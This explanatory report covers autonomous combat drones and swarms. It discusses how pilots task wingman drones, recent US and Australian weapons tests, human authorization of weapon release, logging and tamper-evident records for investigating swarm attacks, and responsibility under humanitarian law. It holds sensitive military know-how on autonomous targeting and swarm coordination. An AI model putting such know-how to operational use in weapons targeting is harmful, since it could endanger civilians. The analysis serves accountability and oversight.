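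The pilot sends a tasking order for wingman 2 to identify contact 7 within five minutes. The wingman plans its own route, finds it doesn't have enough fuel and refuses, so the pilot gives the task to wingman 1. If the refusal gets lost and the pilot takes silence for agreement, no aircraft carries out the task. The pilot's display should therefore show a task as taken only after the wingman has accepted it.

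With an offer, the pilot announces the task to both wingmen, and they bid for it as in the auctions described earlier. Wingman 2 is low on fuel and bids lower, so wingman 1 wins. The pilot sends one message and doesn't need to know how much fuel either has. But if the wingmen can't hear each other, both may go.

If the task is to attack contact 7, the three kinds of instruction divide the target assignment differently.

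| Instruction | Who chose the target | Who chose the wingman | What the wingman decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | The pilot | The pilot | Very little |
| Tasking order | The pilot | The pilot, unless the wingman refuses | Its route, its timing and whether it can do the task |
| Offer | The pilot | The wingmen | Its route, its timing and its bid |

The last row holds only if there are enough wingmen, since otherwise the bids also settle which targets escape.

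The tasking in the F-22 test resembled an order, though nothing published indicates whether the drone could reject it. The test also involved only one wingman, so there were no competing bids. In a demonstration in Australia, one operator aboard an airborne command aircraft took control of two of Boeing's MQ-28 drones for a mission against an airborne target, according to Kadidal in *Ghost Bat works with Wedgetail to destroy airborne target*. Because there was only one target, there was still little to divide between the drones.

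### The American programme

The US Air Force picked General Atomics and Anduril in 2024 to develop its first CCAs. General Atomics' YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's YFQ-44A that October. Flights of the YFQ-42A stopped after one crashed in 2026, then resumed, according to 45eNord.ca's *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44* (2026). In June 2026 the Air Force ordered production versions of both, which drop the prototype "Y" from their names. It plans to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade, have 500 ready for combat by 2032 and eventually have about 1,000.

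The Air Force is buying the mission software separately from the aircraft. Its six-year supplier pool includes Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX's Collins Aerospace and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI started work first, in a competition of two six-month rounds, and the Air Force wants to name one main supplier by summer 2027.

All this depends on the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a set of government-owned open technical standards that lets the Air Force move mission software between aircraft without depending on a single company. Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones with YFQ-44A flight tests* reports that Anduril's aircraft has switched between Shield AI's software and Anduril's own during one flight.

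A shared standard lets every supplier's software receive the same order, but two programs may still carry it out differently. If the order is to defend an area, one program might send its drone out to meet an approaching aircraft while the other keeps its drone inside the area. A pilot used to one program could misjudge the other, so testers would have to give both the same orders and repeat the tests after every major update.

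### What people did in the weapons tests

Four recent tests from the American and Australian programmes released real weapons, though some of these were inert.

| Test | What the drone did | What a person did |
|---|---|---|
| MQ-28, December 2025 | Fired a missile that destroyed a target drone | An operator in another aircraft held the authority to engage |
| YFQ-44A, July 2026 | Fired an inert missile at a digital target | An operator gave the order to engage |
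| YFQ-42A, November 2026 | Fired a missile at a digital target | Unclear |
| MQ-28, reported December 2026 | Dropped an inert bomb at a ground target | An operator at a ground station authorized the release |

The first MQ-28 test, on 8 December 2025, also involved an F/A-18F Super Hornet and an E-7A Wedgetail, which carries a large radar and a crew of controllers. An operator aboard the Wedgetail was responsible for safety and for the decision to engage, and the Super Hornet provided sensor coverage, according to Air Data News' *Australia’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat conducts first autonomous air-to-air missile shot*. Boeing (2025) called this an autonomous weapon engagement. The shot took four human commands, according to the headline of FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input*. That low count doesn't measure how much judgement each command needed.

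Dividing the work between aircraft also adds ways for the attack to fail. If the MQ-28 needed target data from the fighter and permission from the Wedgetail, and each link independently had a 90% chance of working at the right moment, both would work 81% of the time. The operator giving permission would also be relying on an identification made in another aircraft.

Accounts of the YFQ-44A's shot differ on how much the drone did. Anduril's Mark Shushnar, quoted in 45eNord.ca's *Le « drone de chasse » YFQ-44A Fury a tiré son premier missile AIM-120* (2026), said that the company's software received a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and it fired. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* says that the onboard computer sought out the target and locked on, and that a supervisor on the ground gave the order to fire. Anduril's version is more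 plausible because the target was digital and existed only as data, so the drone's radar would have had nothing to find.

Digital targets are a sensible way to check that a missile leaves the aircraft safely and follows its guidance. They don't test identification, because everyone involved knows beforehand that the target is hostile. The YFQ-42A's shot had the same limitation. *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) doesn't identify who authorized the shot.

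In the MQ-28's bomb test, the drone flew itself to a good release position while trying to limit its exposure to simulated threats. Newdick and Rogoway (2026) report in *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon* that the ground operator authorized the attack only after that. By then the software had chosen the direction of approach, which can affect who is in danger if a bomb misses.

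In the three tests where the operator's role is known, the operator was on the ground or in the back of a Wedgetail. F-22 pilots have directed wingmen, but only in simulated combat. There is no public account yet of a wingman releasing a weapon on the order of a pilot flying a fighter, which is the arrangement the programme is meant to deliver.

### Australia, Europe and China

Australia has ordered 18 MQ-28s, most of them test aircraft or early versions. The last of the 18 will be the first with internal weapons bays. In June 2026, MQ-28s flew with F-35s and other crewed jets in Valiant Shield, a multinational exercise in the Pacific (Military Times, *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat makes Farnborough Airshow debut*, 2026).

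European programmes are less advanced, and some rely on American designs. General Atomics plans to build variants of its aircraft in Germany, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026). Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026) reports that Dutch personnel attended a YFQ-44A exercise in Nevada in July 2026, and that the Netherlands and the United States are working on shared standards for semi-autonomous aircraft. Airbus showed a full-size model of its own wingman in Berlin in 2024.

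Turkey's Kizilelma drone fired a missile at an airborne target in November 2025, shortly before the MQ-28 did. Video of the Turkish test shows the missile hitting its target, but Boeing's video of the MQ-28 test does not, according to The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025).

China displayed several fighter-sized uncrewed aircraft at its military parade in September 2025. A parade can't show whether they work with crewed fighters, or who would authorize their weapons. Outside analysts can tell much less about human control in China's programme than in the American or Australian ones.

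### How many wingmen a pilot can handle

The Air Force plans for about 1,000 CCAs alongside 500 crewed fighters, or two for each fighter. Whether one pilot can direct two wingmen in a fight while judging their targets is still mostly a matter of opinion.

The controls have been one difficulty. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet in the cockpit to direct an MQ-20, an older General Atomics drone. A General Atomics vice president later admitted that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is really hard, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*. In a second flight, in February 2026, the pilot used a purpose-built interface to send the drone on patrols, change its waypoints and give it simulated threats to engage. New Atlas' *Skunk Works makes history*, which probably describes the October flight, says the pilot supervised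 the drone and could intervene but didn't approve every action.

Better controls shorten the time it takes to enter an order more than the time it takes to decide whether a contact is hostile. Suppose a wingman works alone for two minutes and then needs ten seconds of attention. By the fan-out formula given earlier, one person could handle thirteen wingmen, and a pilot who can spare only a quarter of their time could handle about three. If having to judge a target raises the attention needed to 30 seconds, the same pilot could handle only one. These numbers are invented, but they show how a pilot who comfortably directs three wingmen on patrol could be overloaded once the wingmen need permission to fire.

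The reports on the F-22 flights give no workload scores, and because the flights used only one drone, they couldn't show how the workload grows as drones are added. The MIT experiment on changing a planner's priorities is only a rough guide, because its participants had no aircraft of their own to fly.

A simulator study could come much closer. The same fighter pilots would fly the same mission with no wingmen, then with two, then with four, and researchers would break the links at moments the pilots couldn't predict. Such studies commonly ask participants to rate their own mental effort and time pressure, but those ratings would miss the most worrying outcome, because a pilot who approves everything without looking would report a light workload. Researchers would also have to include false targets, as in the exercises suggested earlier.

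### Keeping weapon release with a person

In its statement on the July 2026 shot, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (DVIDS, 2026), the Air Force says that CCAs will not use weapons autonomously. The decision to release a weapon remains "exclusively with a human operator", who keeps command and control of the aircraft "at all times".

The same statement quotes General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most important weapons programmes, as saying that the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". This is consistent if the pilot approves each shot and the software handles the launch, but the phrase would also fit a pilot who sets an area and a period beforehand and lets the wingman fire at whatever meets the conditions.

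The United States has no general ban on autonomous weapons release. The Pentagon's 2023 directive allows autonomous weapons after senior officials have reviewed them, so the promise about CCAs is a policy for this programme, which the Air Force could change. New Atlas goes further than the Air Force and wrongly attributes the July fire order to a standard American protocol that forbids autonomous release.

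The statement also doesn't cover what happens when the link fails. Nobody can keep command of an aircraft "at all times" if jamming can cut it off. Taken literally, the promise would mean that a wingman without a link may not fire at all, and commanders might come to see that rule as too great a disadvantage in a war. The programme's testers checked that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely, but in a simulated environment. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* lists what the Air Force still has to test, including performance under electronic interference and with interrupted communications, weapons authorization, and the limits of the drone's tactical autonomy.

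Suppose a pilot approves an attack on contact 7 at 10:00:00, the link fails five seconds later, and the wingman comes within range at 10:00:40. A person chose the target, so the 2023 directive would probably still class the wingman as semi-autonomous if it fired. White's wording would also allow the shot if the contact still met the pilot's conditions. But nobody could have called off the attack in the last 35 seconds, even if contact 7 had turned out to be an airliner.

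## Recording and reconstructing assignments

If contact 7 turned out to be an airliner, investigators would need to establish what the pilot had approved and what information the wingman had when it fired. With one wingman, they could compare two sets of logs. In a decentralized swarm, the assignment results from messages among many drones, some of which may no longer exist.

### Why there is no single record

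Researchers can check a simulated swarm against a complete record. Lott and Honary's simulator logs every visit and every duplicate, and the robots can't consult that log. A real swarm has no such record. Each drone can log only its own sensor readings and calculations and the messages it received, so its log has no entry for a message that never arrived. Numbering the messages helps a little, because a drone that has the fourth and sixth messages from drone A must have missed the fifth. But a drone that has received nothing since the fourth can't tell whether A sent any more.

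The drones' clocks also disagree. If A's clock runs fast by 20 parts in a million, which is ordinary for a cheap quartz clock, it will be 72 milliseconds ahead after an hour. In MIT's test of the asynchronous auction, the agents sent most of their messages within a tenth of a second, so an error that large could reverse the apparent order of two bids. Drones can correct their clocks from satellite navigation signals, but an enemy who jams the radio links may jam those too.

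A one-way attack drone destroys its log when it detonates, so investigators tend to lose the record they need most, the one from the drone that hit the target.

### What a usable log holds

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots carry an "ethical black box", according to *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017). *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) develops the idea into a draft open standard for a device or software module that records sensor data, actuator data and control decisions. The black box is modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder, which keeps 17 to 25 hours of data and then overwrites the oldest. A car's recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds, according to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020). That would be far too short for a swarm, because a drone may win a target many minutes before reaching it.

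The draft standard covers social robots, which mostly don't negotiate with each other. A swarm's logs would also need the messages and the orders.

| Entry | What to record | What it helps investigators establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor evidence | The image behind each target report, with the software's label and confidence | Whether the software had grounds to treat the object as a target |
| Score inputs | Position, fuel, target value and any penalty for civilians nearby | Whether the drone calculated its bid correctly |
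| Messages | Every bid and list sent or received, including those the drone rejected | What the drone knew about the others |
| Versions | The planning software, the recognition model and the orders in force | Which rules the drone was following |
| Human decisions | Approvals, vetoes, recalls and changed priorities, with their conditions and what the operator's screen showed | What a person allowed, and on what information |
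| Logical time | Counters that put events in order without a clock | Which events could have influenced which |

The Golden Horde bombs flew to a fail-safe location because of a faulty software load. This shows why the software version matters, since the planning rules could look correct on paper while the weapon carried different software.

Designers can't foresee everything an investigator will need. *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures* (2016) gives the example of a cleaning robot that logs a bump around the time a vase breaks. The robot may have hit a wall, the vase, or a cat that then knocked the vase over. Logging the robot's position every five seconds might have been enough to tell, but the designers may not have thought to do it. The paper therefore recommends logs that follow a standard format and allow new kinds of entry. A standard format would matter even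 more in a fleet with drones from several makers.

### Ordering events without accurate clocks

Real clocks "may not be perfectly accurate or perfectly synchronised", as the computer scientist Leslie Lamport told Plus Magazine. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, defined "happened before" without using clocks at all:

- if one drone logs two events, the earlier entry happened before the later one;
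- the sending of a message happened before its arrival;
- if event X happened before Y, and Y before Z, then X happened before Z.

Two events that these rules don't connect are concurrent, meaning neither could have influenced the other through the messages on record. Time-of-day stamps can't show this, according to Rutgers University's *Logical clocks*, because they put unrelated events in a meaningless order.

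A Lamport clock is a counter that each drone keeps. The drone adds one at every event and includes the counter in every message. When it receives a message, it takes the larger of its own counter and the sender's, then adds one. An effect therefore always has a higher number than its cause. But a higher number doesn't prove that one event led to the other, since counters rise faster on drones with more events.

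Vector clocks, which Anderson (2007), in *The meaning of “time” in a distributed system*, appears to date to Friedemann Mattern's work of 1989, remove that ambiguity. Each drone keeps one counter for every member of the swarm. It adds one to its own counter at each event. When a message arrives, it also takes the larger of the two values for every member. Event $X$ happened before event $Y$ exactly when

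$$V_k(X) \le V_k(Y) \ \text{for every drone } k, \quad \text{and} \quad V(X) \ne V(Y) .$$

If each event has a higher count than the other for some drone, they are concurrent.

### Reconstructing a broken link

In the earlier auction example, the link between drones A and B failed before the bidding. A and B both took task 1, C took task 2, and no drone took task 3. Suppose C is then destroyed along with its log. Investigators recover these entries from the other two drones.

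| Log | Event | Lamport clock | Vector clock (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claims task 1 with a bid of 10 | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| A | Sends its list | 2 | (2, 0, 0) |
| A | Sets off for task 1 | 3 | (3, 0, 0) |
| B | Claims task 1 with a bid of 9 | 1 | (0, 1, 0) |
| B | Sends its list | 2 | (0, 2, 0) |
| B | Receives C's list, with a bid of 7 on task 2 | 3 | (0, 3, 2) |
| B | Sets off for task 1 | 4 | (0, 4, 2) |

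B's final entry has a zero for A, so B had received no information from A, directly or through C, when it set off. A's final entry has zeros for both B and C, so the two departures were concurrent. The Lamport clocks, at 3 and 4, would not have shown this.

Investigators can then rerun the score formula on the logged positions and other inputs. If they get 10 and 9 again, the drones calculated their bids correctly and the duplicate came from lost communication, since B would have given up task 1 if A's list had arrived. If B's last entry had been (2, 5, 2), B would have received A's list and gone to task 1 anyway, which would point to a fault in B's software.

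B's log also preserves part of C's. The message from C contains C's claim on task 2, and the message's count of 2 shows that C had logged only two events by then, the claim and the sending.

In bundle bidding, each drone keeps time stamps for its news of the others, and these do a similar job. If the drones logged the stamps with every decision, B's log would show recent news of C and none of A. But the stamps are clock times rather than event counts, so they are less reliable for ordering different drones' entries.

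In the asynchronous version, the time stamp on a winning bid doesn't always show when the drone made the bid. Johnson and colleagues describe how a drone that receives a lower competing bid on a task it is winning updates its own stamp to the current time, to confirm that its bid still stands. An investigator who mistook the updated stamp for the original could conclude that drone A bid after drone B when A had bid first, so the log should keep both times. Some rules also compare stamps from different drones, so clock errors can affect the assignment itself as well as its reconstruction.

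Vector clocks order events only within the swarm. Investigators need real time to find out whether a drone committed to its target before or after a bus stopped there. They can use messages between drones to estimate how far apart the drones' clocks are. Suppose A sends a message at 50 milliseconds past the second on its own clock, and B receives it at 10 milliseconds past the same second on B's clock. The message can't arrive before A sends it, so A's clock must be at least 40 milliseconds ahead. If B replies at 30 and A receives the reply at 110, A's clock can be at most 80 milliseconds ahead. Without messages, investigators can't set these limits, so a long partition leaves more doubt about the timing.

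### What the logs leave open

The logs of A and B show that the link failed but not why. Jamming, distance, a hill or a broken transmitter would all leave the same gap, as would a captured drone that withheld its messages. Recording signal strength and background noise would help identify jamming. The logs also can't show whether C reached task 2, or what destroyed it.

Recalculating a bid checks the arithmetic, but not whether task 1 deserved its high value or whether the object in the picture was a truck or a dummy. Similarly, an operator's log can show that someone approved an attack three seconds after the image appeared, which suggests a hurried decision, but not what the operator was thinking.

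Learned policies are harder to explain than rule-based ones. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* predicts that a record of a robot's internal states will reveal exactly why it made an incorrect decision. That is plausible for a rule-based ethical governor like Arkin's, where each state corresponds to a rule. A neural network's internal states are thousands of numbers that don't each correspond to a rule. Investigators could instead rerun the network with one input changed, such as a teammate's last known position, and see whether it still chooses the same target.

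Such a replay has to reproduce the original decision first. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposed method for auditing groups of robots and AI systems, gets exact replays only with fixed model weights, controlled random numbers and one replay running at a time. Running several at once changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which can change the rounding and the result. A drone should therefore log what its software decided as well as the inputs, so that investigators can tell whether a replay has gone wrong.

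### How much the drones would have to store

In the September 2026 simulation by Liu and Zhang, the drones sent an average of 24.4 kB of messages for each completed task. Ten drones completed about 24 tasks, so the swarm sent roughly 0.6 MB. The drones also received about 6.5 kB per task, so a drone that logged everything it sent and received would need an average of 74 kB. These figures leave out signatures and radio overhead, but the total would still be small.

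Images take up far more space than messages. Three compressed photographs of 200 kB each are as large as all the messages the swarm sent. If ten drones each record video at 4 million bits a second for 20 minutes, they produce 6 GB, about 10,000 times as much as the messages.

A memory card can hold that video, so recovering the record is a problem mainly for drones that don't come back, which have to send their logs by radio. Over the 10,000-bit-a-second link in the wingman example, sending 74 kB, much less than a photograph, takes about a minute. A 5 kB crop showing only the target would take four seconds, during which a drone flying at 25 m/s covers 100 m. Designers could have each attack drone send its message log along the way and the crop just before it commits to the target. But the transmission could reveal the drone's position, and jamming would block it when the log is most valuable.

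### Detecting altered logs

An enemy who captures a drone might change its log, and so might someone on the drone's own side after an attack kills civilians. Du and Chen point out that ordinary debugging logs don't prove who wrote each entry, what order the entries were written in, or that none are missing.

Each log entry can include a digital fingerprint of the previous one, as blocks do in the shared ledgers described earlier, which exposes simple edits. But someone who can replace the whole log and every outside copy of its fingerprints can build a new chain that looks valid, according to *Traceable World State* (2026), which presents a robot log that software can replay in order. Someone else therefore has to hold a recent fingerprint, and in a swarm the other drones could do this. A 32-byte fingerprint would add about 6% to Liu and Zhang's largest message, which is 568 bytes. If an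 enemy captured C and rewrote its log, B's copy of the fingerprint would expose any change to entries made before C's last message, but not false readings that C had originally logged.

The prototype in *Traceable World State* doesn't handle several machines writing to one log. It also doesn't recover from a crash that interrupts the last entry, and an attack drone would probably be writing its last entry as it hit the target.

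*Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (2023) describes a method that seals each log entry with part of a long secret key held in tamper-resistant hardware. Investigators need a copy of the key to check the seals. Because a robot may be out of contact with them, operators can generate the key and store a copy before the mission. This advance preparation suits a jammed swarm, but each entry uses up part of the key, so the key must be long enough for the whole flight.

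Devices can also give each other proof of their exchanges, as *Accountability of Things* (2023) discusses for smart devices. If B returned a signed receipt for A's list, A could prove that B had received the list. A missing receipt proves much less, because the receipt itself may have been lost.

In Du and Chen's system, each message carries its author's signature and cites the messages that its author acted on. B's claim on task 1 would cite nothing from A. Software then identifies which messages contributed to a harmful outcome. If two drones hit one vehicle and either would have destroyed it, each gets a responsibility score of one half. Du and Chen intend this as evidence to inform human and legal judgement, not replace it. Their guarantees assume that machines influence each other only through recorded messages, which would not hold for drones that react to seeing a teammate miss. A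 designated recorder, with backup copies, must also collect the messages, and a partition could cut it off from half the swarm. They tested the system on language-model programs and simulated accidents, not on drones.

### Traceability rules and investigations

The Pentagon's 2023 directive applies the department's AI principles to autonomous weapons. One of them, "traceable," calls for staff who understand the technology and for methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit. It mainly concerns how the department develops and documents a system, and it doesn't list what a drone must record in flight. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events, as Du and Chen note, but it exempts systems used only for military purposes.

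Logs are also only part of an investigation. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident staged with volunteers, one of whom wore a powered exoskeleton. To establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again, other volunteers interviewed the injured person and the witnesses and compared their accounts with the black-box data. After a drone attack, investigators may be unable to reach witnesses on the other side of a front line.

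No published investigation of a swarm attack appears to have depended on the drones' logs. Physical evidence can settle some points, as the missing modems did for the later V2Us, but it doesn't show how the software classified the targets. After such an attack, the defenders usually have the wreckage and any surviving memory chips, while the attackers have the orders, the software and any messages the drones sent back. Combining these records would require both sides to cooperate.

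## Who decides on an attack under humanitarian law

Even with complete logs from both sides, investigators couldn't establish who is responsible when a swarm kills civilians without knowing who had a legal duty to prevent it. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places the main duties on the people who plan an attack or decide on it. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about who those people are when drones divide the targets among themselves, and some argue there may be none.

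### The duties in Additional Protocol I

The main text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States and Israel haven't, but most lawyers accept that similar rules bind them as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and regard as legally required.

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". A swarm that shoots down incoming aircraft is therefore attacking too. Under Article 57, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must:

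- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military;
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid harm to civilians or at least minimize it;
- not launch the attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

Verification serves the principle of distinction. An object is a military target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage at the time. A farmer's lorry can become a lawful target while it carries shells and stop being one after soldiers unload it, yet look the same from the air. In *Hunter 2-S Swarming Attack Drones* (Lieber Institute, 2022), Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the US Military Academy, warns that an object's visual features don't always show its legal status.

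Proportionality depends on the harm expected from an attack, not the harm it causes. An attack that kills ten civilians may be lawful if no reasonable commander would have expected them to be there. A commander who expected excessive harm may have acted unlawfully even if the attack killed nobody.

Article 57 also requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The drafters didn't specify who has to act. When Britain joined the protocol, it declared that this duty falls only on people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. On that reading, nobody has the duty once a swarm is out of contact, although planners must still take feasible precautions before launch.

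Article 57 also requires an attacker choosing between military targets that offer a similar advantage to pick the one whose attack should endanger civilians least. Suppose two radar sites are equally useful, one in a village 3 km from the nearest drone and the other in open desert 5 km away. If the score function counts only distance, the swarm will attack the village site first, and if only one drone is left, it will attack only that site. By accepting that score function, the planner arranged for the more dangerous choice without knowing where the drones would be.

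### One attack or many

Article 49 doesn't define where one attack ends and the next begins. Suppose a commander sends a swarm to a district to strike eleven missile launchers in empty fields and a fuel truck beside a clinic. The commander expects the strike on the truck to kill five civilians. If the mission is a single attack, the commander weighs those five deaths against all twelve targets and may find the harm acceptable. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander weighs them against the truck alone, and many lawyers would call the harm excessive.

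Judging each strike separately can also hide harm. Suppose the targets are two bridges on the same supply road, and destroying either one would block it. Each strike would probably kill three civilians. Judged separately, each strike seems to bring the full advantage of blocking the road. Together they would probably kill six civilians, although the second strike adds almost no advantage.

Britain and several other NATO members have declared that military advantage means the advantage of the attack as a whole, not of isolated parts. But Article 51 of the protocol forbids bombardments that treat clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target. So a commander can't make the truck acceptable just by putting it on the same list as the launchers. The cautious course is to judge each target separately, and then the total harm and advantage of the mission.

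The answer also affects who can make the judgement, and when.

| | The mission is one attack | Each strike is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| When someone must weigh the harm | Before launch | Before each strike |
| Who can do it | The commander and planners | An operator with a working link, or people who judged that strike in advance |
| What remains during the flight | The duty to cancel or suspend | A new decision for every target |
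| What this view can hide | A strike that would be excessive alone | Strikes that add little to one another |

A commander who launches a swarm and then loses contact has already decided on the attack if the whole mission counts as one attack. If each strike counts as a separate attack, the commander has to show that the judgement made at launch still covered a strike half an hour later.

### Who decided on the truck

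Suppose a commander launches eight drones at 10:00 with a list of twelve enemy vehicles to attack. A planner has given each vehicle a value, and an operator has approved the list. At 10:30, drone C crashes on its way to a truck, and drone D takes over its target. By then a family has stopped beside the truck, and D's warhead kills them along with the driver.

One position is that the commander decided on this attack by launching the swarm, and the algorithm only carried it out. Nasu comes close to this view. He argues that the weapon doesn't need to understand the law, because commanders must make sure it operates within legal limits. He also describes choosing a target as an elaborate human process that draws on intelligence and the aims of the mission, and in his main case an operator has selected the target before the swarm attacks. On this view, D striking instead of C matters no more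 than which of two identical missiles a crew fires.

Verbruggen (2019) gives the best reply in *The Question of Swarms Control*, a paper for the European Union's network of disarmament institutes. She argues that a swarm is more like a group of armed vehicles than a munition. It can do far more after launch than a missile can, and its members respond to each other, so people also need some control after launch. The commander in the example knew about the truck, so the decision to launch covers it. But it covers an attack at 10:30 only if the commander had good reason to expect that no civilians would be there by then. If the commander had instead authorized attacks on any military vehicle in an area, the decision to launch would have set the conditions for an attack but not the target.

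Article 57 covers those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it, so the planner is also a decider in the legal sense. If the planner had given the truck a value of 5 instead of 40, D might have gone to another vehicle. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe military decisions as a chain in which each person's choices limit the next. For example, a targeting specialist who nominates one target over others narrows what the commander will see. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli also quote the political scientist Neta Crawford, who suggests that the causes of many civilian deaths may lie in the organization and not with whoever drops the bomb.

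Treating an attack as the decision of several people is more realistic than attributing it to one person pressing a button, but it makes blame harder to assign. If an analyst, a planner, a lawyer and a commander each relied on the others' work, each may have acted reasonably even though the attack killed a family. Each still has their own duties, however, so the commander can't escape the duty to verify targets by pointing to the planner.

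The operator approved the list at 10:00 and may be the only person who could have seen the family. With a clear picture and a working link, the operator had to stop D. If the picture arrived eight seconds before impact, on one of eight screens, the duty may have been impossible to meet. Verbruggen questions whether it is fair to hold operators responsible for weapons they struggle to control. She also reports that an order sent at the wrong moment can break up a swarm that is still gathering, so it is sometimes better to wait. Waiting is hard to reconcile with a duty to suspend an attack as soon as a mistake becomes apparent.

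The developer who wrote the rule that made D take over from C usually did so long before anyone had this truck in mind, so it is hard to call that work planning an attack. Verbruggen's comparison of two American air defence systems, drawn from Scharre's work, shows that designers can still decide a lot. Commanders using the naval system Aegis write their own rules for each mission, and someone has to insert a physical key before it can fire. Crews of the Patriot missile system choose among modes that its makers programmed, so the designers' intentions have more influence on each engagement.

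Swarm operators will probably choose from prepared plays in much the same way. Regardless of job title or employer, an engineer who adjusts the target values at the commander's request the night before a mission is much closer to planning an attack than one who wrote the bidding software years earlier.

### The argument that nobody decided

On another view, no person decided to attack this target. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) says the user of an autonomous weapon "does not know or choose the specific target". The weapon's surroundings trigger the strike. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that without meaningful human control there is no clear perpetrator and victims lose their route to a remedy.

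*Killer Robots* (2007), by the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow, is the best-known philosophical argument that nobody can be held responsible for deaths caused by a weapon that learns and makes its own choices. Sparrow argues that the programmers aren't responsible for choices they couldn't predict, provided they warned about the risk. The commander isn't responsible either, because the more autonomous the weapon is, the less its choices are the commander's. The machine can't be responsible because nobody can meaningfully punish it. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical. He compares them to child soldiers, whom commanders can't fully control but who aren't fully responsible for what they do.

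His critics dispute how much control responsibility requires. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander can be responsible because being in command gives enough control over whether the weapon does harm. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that authorities can set a tolerable failure rate for autonomous weapons, as they do for engineered products such as bridges. Anyone who builds a weapon below that standard, or uses it outside its limits, is to blame. If the weapon meets a fair standard and still kills a civilian, there may be nobody to blame, but in their view that doesn't make using it wrong.

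The dispute is over whether a person must control the particular death or only the risk of it. People already accept that someone who lays a mine is responsible for the deaths it causes, even without knowing who will step on it. But Sparrow could answer that a mine doesn't choose, and that laying one where civilians walk is wrong for reasons everyone can foresee. His argument is stronger against learned policies such as HG-STR than against fixed-formula auctions, whose results a planner can foresee much better.

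In the truck example, somebody decided on the target, because the truck was on the list. The argument that nobody decided is stronger when the drones find their own targets. It would be strongest for the V2Us that Ukraine recovered without modems, if their software chose the targets, because nobody could learn after launch what they had selected. Even then, someone chose the area, the time and a weapon that nobody could recall. The law treats these as choices of means and methods, so people remain answerable for them.

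In *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems*, Boulanin and Bo (2023) note that states already agree that machines can't be held accountable. For Boulanin and Bo, the open question is how people would answer for violations in practice. Esther Reed starts from a similar point in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, and argues for a mechanism that can assign accountability for these weapons instead of relying on ordinary rules to identify the responsible person.

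### Whether a swarm adds a new problem

A sceptic could accept all this and still deny that swarms change anything. If one autonomous weapon may attack a truck within limits that people have set, it shouldn't matter legally which of eight identical weapons does so, since the limits and the target are the same and one commander launched them all. Grimal and Sundaram (2018), in *Combat Drones*, call it overly simplistic to conclude that the law on single drones automatically covers drones acting together. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli take a middle position, finding many similarities between the debates on swarms and on autonomous weapons but arguing that interactions between the machines make a swarm harder to control.

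The sceptic's argument holds for identical drones that share a launch point, a warhead and a deadline. It weakens when any of these differ, because reassignment can then bring in a weapon or an arrival time that nobody judged, even with an operator's approval. Article 57 requires people to take care in choosing the means of attack, which includes the warhead.

The drones in the Emirati swarm that Nasu's article describes decide among themselves how many of them a target needs, based on its size, shape and category, according to their maker. Military planners normally do this work, called weaponeering, before an attack, using data on the target and the likely damage. Nasu argues that delegating part of it doesn't in itself break the rule on distinction. But if planners assess the civilian harm from two warheads and the swarm sends five, their assessment doesn't cover the actual attack. A limit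 on the number of drones per target would keep the swarm within what they assessed.

Unplanned duplicates are a similar problem, except that nobody chose the second weapon. Accidents also happen with single weapons, but in a swarm testers can measure how often this one happens. In Lott and Honary's simulations with poor links, even the better methods led to roughly one repeat visit for every eight targets. Suppose a first warhead is expected to harm two civilians and a second one two more. A 12% chance of a duplicate raises the expected harm from 2 to 2.24, and the worst method's 34% rate raises it to 2.68. A commander who has seen such figures can't treat a duplicate as a surprise and should include it in the judgement of proportionality.

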